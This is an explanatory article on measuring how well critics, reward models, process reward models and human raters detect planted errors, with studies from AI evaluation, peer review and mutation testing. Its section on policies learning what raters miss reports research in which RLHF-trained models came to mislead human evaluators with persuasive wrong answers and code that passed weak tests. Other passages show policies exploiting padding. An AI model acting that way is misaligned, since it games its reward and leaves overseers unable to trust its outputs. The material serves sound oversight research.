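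A lenient grader inflates recall. If any remark about the right paragraph counts as a hit, a critic that comments on every paragraph will score 100%. Nguyen and colleagues require the critic to quote the altered text, then have a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation describes the planted error. A rating of 3 or more counts as a hit. Scoring verdicts without explanations is even riskier, since Kamoi and colleagues found that open models often gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. One way to test a grader is to give it the critic's reviews of the unedited copies and ask whether they name the flaw planted in the edited ones. Since the unedited copies don't contain that flaw, frequent matches would show that the grader is too generous or that the critic makes the same generic complaints about every text.

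Training a critic on planted errors can also inflate its recall on a test made the same way. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from the same process as its planted test bugs. CriticGPT without the search procedure did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Critics trained only on unaltered code, with no planted bugs, did worse on both kinds of bug.

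A prompt that lists the planted types has a similar effect. Of the six backtests in which test-period data had leaked into the preparation of the inputs, DeepSeek found one without the list and all six with it. An evaluator can check for this effect by planting some flaw types that appear in neither the critic's training data nor its prompt, and reporting recall on them separately. This check does not measure how closely the planted flaws resemble a policy's own mistakes.

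## How can one find the errors a reward model fails to mark down?

A critic describes a flaw in words, but a reward model usually returns only a number, so an evaluator has to compare the model's scores for the same response with and without the flaw.

### The paired test

Let $y$ be a sound response to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ a copy with one planted flaw. The reward model scores each separately, and the *score margin* is

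$$m = r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})$$

A positive margin means the flaw lowered the response's reward. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs with a positive margin, which is the detection rate with every pair weighted equally. A model that gave random scores would reach about 50%, so a pairwise accuracy of 60% is only about 10 points better than chance.

A tie counts as a miss, and ties are common when a general language model writes its score as text. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the best of several long responses, usually four. It succeeded 60.9% of the time when it saw them together, but only 41.1% when it scored each one separately and a tie for first place counted as a failure. A reward model that scores outputs one at a time during training should be evaluated the same way.

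Margins from different reward models aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own scale. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of that model's scores in a typical GRPO group puts the margins on a common scale.

### How a model can rank pairs correctly and still reward the flaw

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 pairs through a reward model, each containing a sound response and a flawed one. The flaw lowers the score by 0.2 in 95 pairs and has no effect in the other five, so pairwise accuracy is 95%. The evaluator then adds a few paragraphs of harmless filler to the sound responses, and their scores rise by 0.5.

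If the policy writes one response of each kind for a prompt, GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Short and sound | 1.0 | −0.56 |
| Short and flawed | 0.8 | −1.30 |
| Long and sound | 1.5 | +1.30 |
| Long and flawed | 1.3 | +0.56 |

Training reinforces the long flawed response and discourages the short sound one, even though the reward model ranks both matched pairs correctly. The long sound response still gets the highest reward, so a policy that can easily write such responses may end up producing few flaws. The danger is greater when writing more introduces errors, for instance because each extra paragraph adds a claim that could be false.

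Pairwise accuracy can't reveal this problem because the two responses in each pair have the same length. The evaluator has to compare the margin for the flaw (0.2) with the effect of changes that shouldn't matter (0.5).

### Control edits

A *control edit* changes a response without making it better or worse, so the score should stay about the same. Examples include rewording a sentence or turning a paragraph into bullet points. *DynaCF* (2026) applies such edits only to the better response in a pair. It then records how far the margin between the two scores moves and whether the edited response now scores below the worse one, which would mean that a change of style outweighed a difference in quality.

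Control edits also have to rule out the possibility that a reward model lowers the score because a planted sentence is awkward rather than because it is false. The sound and flawed copies therefore need to match in length and style. Human and machine editors often change more than they should, so the copies have to be checked. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses two language models to rate rewrites from 1 to 10 on whether they made the intended change and kept the rest of the response.

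The largest test of control edits comes from Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, who examined 26 reward models. They made ten kinds of change, five to the prompt (such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link) and five to the responses (such as synonyms, extra length or translation). For each pair of responses, they converted the margin $m$ between the better and worse response into a confidence:

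$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

If an edit reduces the margin between two responses from 2 to 1, the reward model still ranks them correctly, but its confidence in that ranking falls from 88% to 73%.

To test whether such drops are systematic, Zang and colleagues calculate the change in confidence for every pair. If the edit has no systematic effect, a rise is as likely as a fall of the same size. They therefore flip the sign of each change at random, thousands of times, and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in 4 of 9,999 trials, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005.

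Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on chat responses, although their table marks at least one significant drop for 22. Translation caused a significant drop in all 22, and synonyms did in 20. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code.

A failure here means that the model's confidence fell, but the model may still have ranked most pairs correctly. Some drops may be reasonable, since a clumsy synonym can make a sentence false, and Zang and colleagues themselves describe synonym replacement and translation as changing the core of a response's meaning.

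The test can also miss the problem in the invented example. Its formal definition applies an edit to both responses in a pair, so if extra length adds 0.5 to both scores, the margin and the confidence stay the same. Only four models lost significant confidence when the responses became longer, but the other 22 may still give a bonus for length. Measuring that bonus requires comparing each response's score before and after the edit.

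### Errors in long responses

The position of a flaw can matter as much as its type. For *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang and colleagues built a *needle test*. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each response, and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in the other, so a reward model couldn't succeed just by noticing an insertion. Each response had one insertion point for every thousand tokens, which gave 7,200 pairs.

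The test covered only two models, and its results are heat maps without an overall figure. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell on longer responses. It was also more likely to miss errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. The other model, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters that outputs a score directly, was less affected by length but detected errors near the end more reliably than earlier ones.

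Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the pairs used to train such models differ mostly in their later parts. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who always plants the flaw in the last paragraph would overestimate the Skywork model's detection rate. Training a policy on the model's scores would also do less to discourage a false claim in an introduction than the same claim in a conclusion.

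### Flawed proofs with a proof checker as the oracle

In most paired tests, someone has to judge whether the planted flaw is really a flaw. Formal proofs avoid this difficulty because a program can check them. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, used Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from precise rules. Their benchmark has 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs, 50 for each of five strategies. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all five:

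- **Small edit:** change one detail of a correct proof, such as which assumption a step uses.
- **Misleading comments:** take a prover's failed proof and add comments that defend its faulty reasoning.
- **Python code:** answer with an ordinary program where the task requires a Lean proof.
- **Typical mistake:** write a proof containing an error that automated provers often make.
- **Long wrong proof:** write a lengthy, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

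For the small edits, misleading comments and typical mistakes, Lean confirmed that the incorrect proofs failed. The paper does not list this check for the long proofs, and Lean can't check Python code.

Each model was given both proofs and chose the better one, then chose again with the order reversed. It got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. This rule matters because many models favour one position. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second.

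| Model | Small edit | Misleading comments | Python code | Typical mistake | Long wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 38% | 46% | 36% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 16% | 24% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

Selene and CompassJudger, two models trained to judge responses, almost always rejected Python but did worse than guessing on typical mistakes and long wrong proofs. CompassJudger judged only one of the 50 long proofs correctly, which suggests that it rewards proofs for looking sophisticated.

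Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, but it also wrote the flaws, which may have helped it recognise them. When it scored each proof separately, as a reward model would in training, it gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs.

Only the small edits are strictly paired tests. In the other four strategies, the incorrect proof is a different piece of work that may also differ in length and style. The results also don't show whether these models would be useful in training provers. Lean already separates valid proofs from invalid ones, and Ulusan and colleagues want a reward model mainly to give partial credit to proofs that nearly work, but their pairs don't test whether it can do this.

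### Planting a wrong step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. One can therefore plant a wrong step and check whether the model lowers its score there. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the score stays high for two correct steps and drops sharply at the third, which contains the error.

Scores after the first error are harder to interpret, because a later step may apply a correct method to a wrong number, and it is unclear whether such a step is right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole solution up to each step, which stays wrong once it contains an error. The test is then whether the model finds the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if there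 is none.

The planted error also has to carry through the rest of the solution. If an editor changes a number in step 3 but leaves step 4 alone, the model may detect only the contradiction between the two steps. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) avoids this by starting from chains of formal logic. The method plants an error in one step, recomputes the later steps from it, and uses a logic program to check that the planted step is invalid. It then translates the sound and flawed chains into ordinary language with the same names and background.

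On 100 of these chains, GPT-5 judged 86.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in 57.5% of chains. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error is a harder skill, but much of the gap may arise because it requires several correct judgements in a row. To locate a first error in step 4, a model has to judge the first four steps correctly. If each judgement has an independent 86.6% chance of being right, all four are right 56% of the time.

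Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, planted errors on a larger scale. GPT-4o rewrote correct mathematical solutions to include particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction or a missing condition. The solutions averaged 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 were wrong. The models are now old, but the results show how misleading an overall accuracy can be:

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps detected | J |
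|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.08 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 89.0% | 49.8% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 |

At the benchmark's average proportions, RLHFlow would classify about 82% of all steps correctly and GPT-4o about 79%, so RLHFlow would look slightly better even though it misses 87% of the wrong steps. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a safer summary used by the benchmark ProcessBench, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. For a model with 20% accuracy on flawed solutions and 95% on correct ones, the ordinary average is 57.5%, but the harmonic mean is 33%. A model that marks every solution correct gets zero.

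Even a sharp drop in the score of the right step may have little effect on the reward, depending on how the training code combines the step scores. Suppose a sound solution has ten steps that each score 0.8, and a planted error lowers one of them to 0.2. The average falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. If the policy then adds ten steps that restate earlier results, and each scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.82, so the wrong solution gets a higher reward than the sound one. If the reward were the lowest step score, the wrong solution would get 0.2 with or without the padding.

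In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found that padding of this kind can raise the scores that real models give. They applied control edits to 4,687 mathematical solutions and counted how often the score rose by more than 10%. Adding redundant steps raised it by that much for 47.6% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 22.4% with Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd was more sensitive to reordering the steps, which raised its score by more than 10% in 32.8% of cases.

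These edits need checking too. Annotators who examined a sample judged 11.3% of the reordered solutions invalid, and Shihab and colleagues removed those identified as invalid. A model can also pass the control test for the wrong reason. Redundant steps raised an RLHFlow model's score in only 1.9% of cases, but its scores were only weakly correlated with correctness to begin with (0.10).

### What a table by error type adds

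A single score can rank reward models by errors that hardly matter. In the proof benchmark, Selene averages 44% across the five strategies and GPT-5.2 averages 37%. Without the Python pairs, Selene drops to 32% and GPT-5.2 stays at 37%. Anyone training a Lean prover can reject Python with a simple check, so GPT-5.2 is the better choice for the errors that remain.

An overall score can also hide a change for the worse. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model that checks responses to questions about images against a list of criteria. Where possible, the model only extracts the response's answer, without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. Yu and colleagues tested this design on ordinary responses and on four types of bad response, with 250 of each type. The last four columns give the false acceptance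 rates:

| Design | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model also sees the correct answer | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

The designs are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, and the one without the comparison program is the most accurate. But that design accepts more bad responses of every type than the standard design does. Even the standard design accepts 12 times as many responses written to fool it as irrelevant responses.

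The table also shows what to repair. For example, the standard design is weak at detecting missing final answers, so it needs a separate check that the response gives one. Yu and colleagues explain that these responses often mention the correct answer while working through the problem but never give it as the final answer. A reward model that fills in the missing conclusion would teach the policy that it doesn't need to write one.

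## How often do human raters notice flaws planted in what they rate?

Many reward models learn to predict the judgements of human raters, who score responses or choose between them. If raters overlook a flaw, their judgements don't reflect it, so the reward model can't learn from them to mark it down. Raters therefore need their own audit, ideally before anyone trains a reward model on their judgements.

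### Setting up the audit

Human raters can be tested on the same matched pairs of flawed and clean outputs that are used to test a critic, but people remember what they have read and may guess that they are being tested. The auditor should therefore send the two versions of each output to different raters, mix them unlabelled into the ordinary queue, and keep the usual instructions, pay and time limits.

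Raters give their normal rating first and then explain it in a sentence or two, because asking about errors beforehand would prompt them to look for errors. The difference between the average ratings of the flawed and clean copies shows how much the flaw lowers the reward, and the explanations show how often raters noticed it.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, used a similar design with radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a setting where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in this review.

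People miss more of what they seldom see, which is called the *prevalence effect*. Screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas standard laboratory searches have a target in half of the trials. So an audit in which half the items are flawed could greatly overstate how often raters catch a rare flaw, such as a security hole. For 50 planted flaws to make up only 1% of the queue, the queue must contain 5,000 items.

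Clean copies, which have no planted flaws, help show whether raters have become better at noticing flaws or just more willing to report them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task to make targets seem more common. Participants found more targets, but mostly because they had become more willing to report something. In one experiment, their false alarms almost tripled, and they became no better at telling targets from non-targets.

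Many rating projects plant bad items as attention checks, but these are usually too crude to give a useful detection rate. The checks in *Play Favorites* (2025) included responses with the words of each sentence in reverse order and responses missing up to a third of their characters. Annotators passed more than 97% of the checks in the final dataset, after the project had removed annotators who failed repeatedly. When the texts are long, raters can fail even an easy check. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check that the researchers had designed to be simple and visible.

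### Peer reviewers and planted weaknesses

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by planting flaws in papers since the 1990s. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, or 25%. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review*, an editorial on the trial, that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of spotting each weakness, only 10% would have found none, so some reviewers were probably much worse than others.

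A larger trial gave similar results. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed reviews by the medical journal *BMJ*'s reviewers of three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The trial began with 607 reviewers, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

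Training helped only a little. Schroter and colleagues' original report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), found that reviewers who had used a self-taught course caught 3.14 major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months after the training, there was no longer any evidence of a benefit. A Cochrane review of 10 studies concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

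The trial also shows why an audit should plant one flaw per item. The untrained reviewers found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of them recommended rejecting it. A reviewer with an independent 24% chance of noticing each of nine errors has about a 91% chance of noticing at least one. A paper with nine errors can therefore get a bad rating even though most reviewers would miss any given one. Schroter and colleagues add that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, which would make the count for each error too low.

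Raters who suspect an audit may work harder. The reviewers in Schroter and colleagues' trial knew the papers were part of a study, and some discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of those reviewers assumed the work must be good, while others realised someone had corrupted it and searched more carefully.

Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers behave differently when they know they are being studied, which is called the *Hawthorne effect*. They sent the paper with planted flaws to one group as an ordinary submission, without mentioning a study, and found no significant differences between their groups in the number of weaknesses reported. van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans also saw no apparent Hawthorne effect in another trial of peer review. Paid raters may react more strongly to knowing they are being tested, because they can lose work if they fail a check.

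### Errors in medical answers

Raters of chatbot responses can miss even more. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers check each section of 541 chatbot answers to medical questions. GPT-5 checked the same sections. Where the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, a medical expert and a fact-checker separately decided whether the section contained an error.

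| Who checked | Errors found, by the medical experts' verdicts | Precision | Errors found, by the fact-checkers' verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Most of these were natural errors, so their total number is unknown. An error that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 flagged usually never reached the experts, which makes the shares found look too high. But the experts also upheld some complaints about citations and missing information, which the annotators had not been asked to check, and this makes the annotators' share look too low. The verdicts are also uncertain, since two fact-checkers judging the same section disagreed 33% of the time and pairs of medical experts disagreed 19% of the time.

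The researchers prompted the chatbot to insert a factual error in 140 of the answers. In 35 sections that should have contained an error, neither the annotators nor GPT-5 reported one, though the chatbot may have failed to insert some of these errors.

The medical professionals among the annotators found only 11–12% of the errors, compared with 22–23% for the students and 35–37% for the AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they already knew. But the groups checked different sections, so looking things up may not fully explain the gap.

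Treating such annotators' labels as correct when evaluating another signal can give very wrong results. Annotators unanimously marked only six sections as having an error. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections on which annotators agreed and trusted those labels, they would have measured GPT-5's precision as 2% instead of 90%. An auditor might then have discarded a useful critic because it reported real errors that people had missed.

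### Do more raters help?

How often raters notice planted flaws depends on how the auditor combines their verdicts. Suppose each rater notices 21% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound sections, and that raters' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Flaws detected | Sound sections marked down | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 21.0% | 5.0% | 0.16 |
| Three raters, any complaint counts | 50.7% | 14.3% | 0.36 |
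| Three raters, at least two must complain | 11.4% | 0.7% | 0.11 |

Majority voting makes detection worse here because two raters rarely notice the same flaw. Averaging the three raters' scores does not change the expected deduction for a flaw, but it makes the deduction less variable.

Counting a complaint from any of the three raters catches more flaws than relying on one rater only if the raters miss different flaws. In Cecil and Freedman's study, experts received 834 sections, 389 of them only because GPT-5 had flagged them. GPT-5 also missed errors that annotators caught, so combining people with a model may catch more flaws than adding another person who tends to miss the same ones.

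### Noticing a flaw and lowering the score

Cecil and Freedman's annotators rated each answer as a whole for accuracy before checking its sections. These ratings correlated at only −0.39 with the share of sections that contained errors. Most answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating had an error in at least one section. A reward model trained on ratings of whole answers would get little information about such errors.

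In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used a regression to estimate how much different types of error lowered an output's overall rating. Crowdworkers marked ten types of error in 900 outputs, and a separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5. Refusing a request had the largest effect, while false statements and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller ones.

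A small deduction can mean that raters noticed the false statement but considered it minor, or that they didn't notice it. The average deduction is 0.27 points whether raters notice 90% of false statements and deduct 0.3 points for each, or notice 27% and deduct a full point for each. Clearer rating instructions could fix the small penalty, but raters who miss the statements need more time or better ways to check facts. Hosking and colleagues' regression cannot separate these causes because different people marked the errors and gave the overall ratings. An audit can separate them by collecting a rating and an explanation from the same person.

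Raters should count as noticing a flaw only if their explanation names it, because one flaw can lead them to report others. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked the mismatched responses as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

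Tone can also hide errors. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They acted as the experts themselves, checking 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the experts did, and the gap was wider for assertive responses and narrower for cautious ones. The experts found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in responses in the models' normal tone, but the crowdworkers found more. Assertive responses also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

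This experiment compared overall error rates, so it does not show what share of individual errors the crowdworkers caught. The auditor could test this more directly by planting errors. They could write the same false claim once tentatively and once confidently, make a true version of each, and give the four versions to different raters.

### When the policy learns what raters miss

If confident errors get better ratings, training may produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often evaluators misjudged a model's output before and after the model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For reading questions, the model chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. For programming,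 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions.

For reading questions, the training reward came from one of two reward models based on human judgements. For programming, the researchers had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The table gives the evaluators' false acceptance rates:

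| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the policies little or no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain the increase. A lack of effort does not explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). These later programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

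Researchers disagree about how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy for a policy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, though they describe their own evidence as partial.

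The criticism concerns how the policies came to write such outputs. The evaluators' verdicts still show that the same kind of rater, under the same time limit, can detect two policies' errors at very different rates. An audit before training would have estimated the programming evaluators' detection rate at about 70%, but it was 52% for the trained policy. On reading questions with the task-specific reward model, the rate fell from 59% to 35%, which is worse than guessing between the two answers.

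An auditor can prepare for such a drop by planting some flaws of the kinds that fooled these evaluators, such as a wrong answer backed by a consistent argument and invented statistics, or a faulty program that passes simple tests. If raters catch 70% of ordinary planted errors but only 40% of persuasive ones, their detection rate could fall sharply once the policy learns to write persuasively.

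## Do planted errors stand in for the errors models really make?

Scores on mutants and other planted errors are useful only if a signal that catches more planted errors also catches more natural ones.

This assumption can mean two different things. The stronger claim is that the rates are equal, so a critic that catches 80% of planted errors will catch about 80% of natural ones. The weaker claim is that planted errors put signals in the right order, even if the rates differ. Suppose an auditor measures three critics on planted errors, then on natural errors in essays and in code:

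| Critic | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught in essays | Natural errors caught in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 80% |

For essays, the critics catch planted errors far more often than real ones, but the planted errors still identify the best critic. For code, the three critics catch an average of 75% of both kinds of error, but the critic that does best on planted errors does worst on real ones. Choosing between signals only requires ranking them correctly, while predicting how many wrong outputs training will reward requires accurate detection rates.

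### Mutants and programmers' bugs

Software engineers have tested both claims on real bugs. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 known faults found during testing and use. They drew 5,000 suites of 100 tests at random from a large pool. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

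The study also used seven much smaller programs with hand-planted faults. The suites caught 90–99% of the mutants in these programs but only 63–93% of the hand-planted faults. Andrews and colleagues conclude that hand-planted faults are harder to detect than real ones. However, the people who prepared these programs threw out about 38% of the proposed faults because too many tests caught them, and 18% because they were too hard to detect. The difficulty of a planted set therefore depends heavily on how its makers filter it. None of the programs had both real and hand-planted faults, so differences between the programs may also have affected the comparison.

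Equal averages do not show that mutants rank test suites correctly. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same space program with a different mutation tool. They found only a weak correlation between a suite's mutation score and the share of real faults it caught, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a test the developers had written to expose it. If the new test also detected mutants that the old suite had missed, they called the fault *coupled* to those mutants. They found that 73% of the faults were coupled to mutants.

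For the other 95 faults, exposing the fault killed no additional mutants. Better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of these, for example by swapping two arguments in a function call. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for the remaining 63:

| Kind of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 |
| Extra code that the developers had to delete | 7 |
| Call to a related but wrong function | 5 |
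| Missing safeguard that exists elsewhere in the program | 4 |
| Numerical errors, such as overflow | 4 |
| Broken rule about how to use a library | 3 |
| One particular wrong value | 3 |

One of the numerical errors was to test whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. On a computer, the product of two non-zero numbers can also come out as zero. The most common kind of error, using the wrong algorithm, is also a mistake that a policy can easily make.

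Coupling can also be slight. The new test killed 28 more mutants on average when it reached lines that the old suite had never run, but only two more when it reached no new lines, and 41% of the tests in the latter group killed no additional mutants. In a file with 500 mutants, two extra kills raise the mutation score by 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to overlook even though the suite now catches a real bug.

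### The dispute over suite size

Just and colleagues also compared thousands of automatically generated test suites and found that those with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the real fault. The correlation was usually moderate or strong. But the study did not hold the number of tests constant, and having more tests tends to help a suite both kill mutants and catch faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, measured the correlation between mutation score and fault detection for 299 real faults in Java and C programs. When test suites varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they were only about 0.05 to 0.20.

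Chen and colleagues object that these low numbers are partly a statistical artefact. A suite either catches a given fault or misses it, and a yes/no outcome can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If $p$ is the share of suites that catch the fault and the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi\,p(1-p)}}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The limit is about 0.8 when half the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

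Fixing the suite size often pushes $p$ close to 0 or 1. Of the 6,068 tests available for a compiler, 23 detect one particular fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.70 when suite sizes varied. For another fault, which only one test detects, the correlation was higher at fixed sizes (0.57 to 0.70) than at varying sizes (0.39). If suite size explained the original correlations, fixing it should have lowered both.

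Chen and colleagues also argue that developers don't pick a number of tests and then choose them at random. They built some suites by adding only tests that ran new code, and others by adding only tests that killed a new mutant. Both kinds caught more faults than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by mutants worked no better than choosing them by coverage until the suite had covered all the code it could, but adding tests that killed new mutants after that point worked best.

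Someone choosing a reward does not need to hold suite size constant. If a larger suite catches more natural errors, it is the better reward, whatever the reason, provided it is practical to run and accepts correct programs. Controlling for size shows whether a mutation score adds information beyond the number of tests, which matters most when the candidate suites are about the same size.

### Why these results can all hold

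Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, used a stricter definition of coupling, in which a mutant was strongly coupled to a fault only if it made exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons. They mutated only the lines that each bug fix had changed, where a match is most likely. Of 32,002 mutants, 9.92% were strongly coupled, but 74 of the 144 faults had at least one such mutant.

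The 9.92% depends on the choice of operators. One operator, which replaces a function's return value, produced 58% of the mutants. Across all operators, 21% of the mutants did not compile, so no test could run on them.

Most faults therefore have a similar mutant, although most mutants do not resemble any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues found the same pattern with a looser measure of similarity. Half of their faults had a mutant that behaved almost identically, but only about 1% of mutants were even moderately similar to the fault under study.

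Mutants can resemble real faults even if the mutation score is a poor guide to whether a test suite catches a particular fault. Suppose a program has 1,000 mutants and 10 of them behave like a certain bug. A suite that kills 800 mutants could have killed anywhere from none to all of those 10. A suite that kills 995 must have killed at least five of them, because only five mutants survive, and it is much more likely to catch the bug.

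Results for the test suites with the highest mutation scores fit this example. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites with random suites of the same size. For faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. They were not significantly better at catching 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults.

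The average detection rates in the space program can also be equal because mutants and real faults are about equally hard to catch on average, even if no individual mutant resembles a real fault.

A reward audit usually covers hundreds of tasks, so much of the noise from irrelevant mutants should average out. But the mutants lack wrong algorithms on every task, and averaging can't fix that. All these studies also used bugs written by people, and a policy may make such mistakes in different proportions.

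### Natural and induced errors in models' answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models on both ordinary mistakes and *induced* errors, which come from models that researchers have prompted to answer badly. In most of the benchmark, a reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and succeeds if the good one gets the highest score. Random scores would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the results of the model with the best overall average, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters:

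| Subset | Source of the responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | Ordinary outputs | 66.3% |
| Mathematics | Ordinary outputs | 77.6% |
| Factual accuracy | Ordinary and induced | 84.6% |
| Safety | Ordinary and induced | 96.7% |
| Staying on the question | Bad responses induced | 98.4% |

The model did worst where all the errors were natural and best where they were all induced. But the subsets also test different skills, so the source of the errors may not explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite result on two of the subsets, scoring 89.8% in mathematics and 80.5% on staying on the question.

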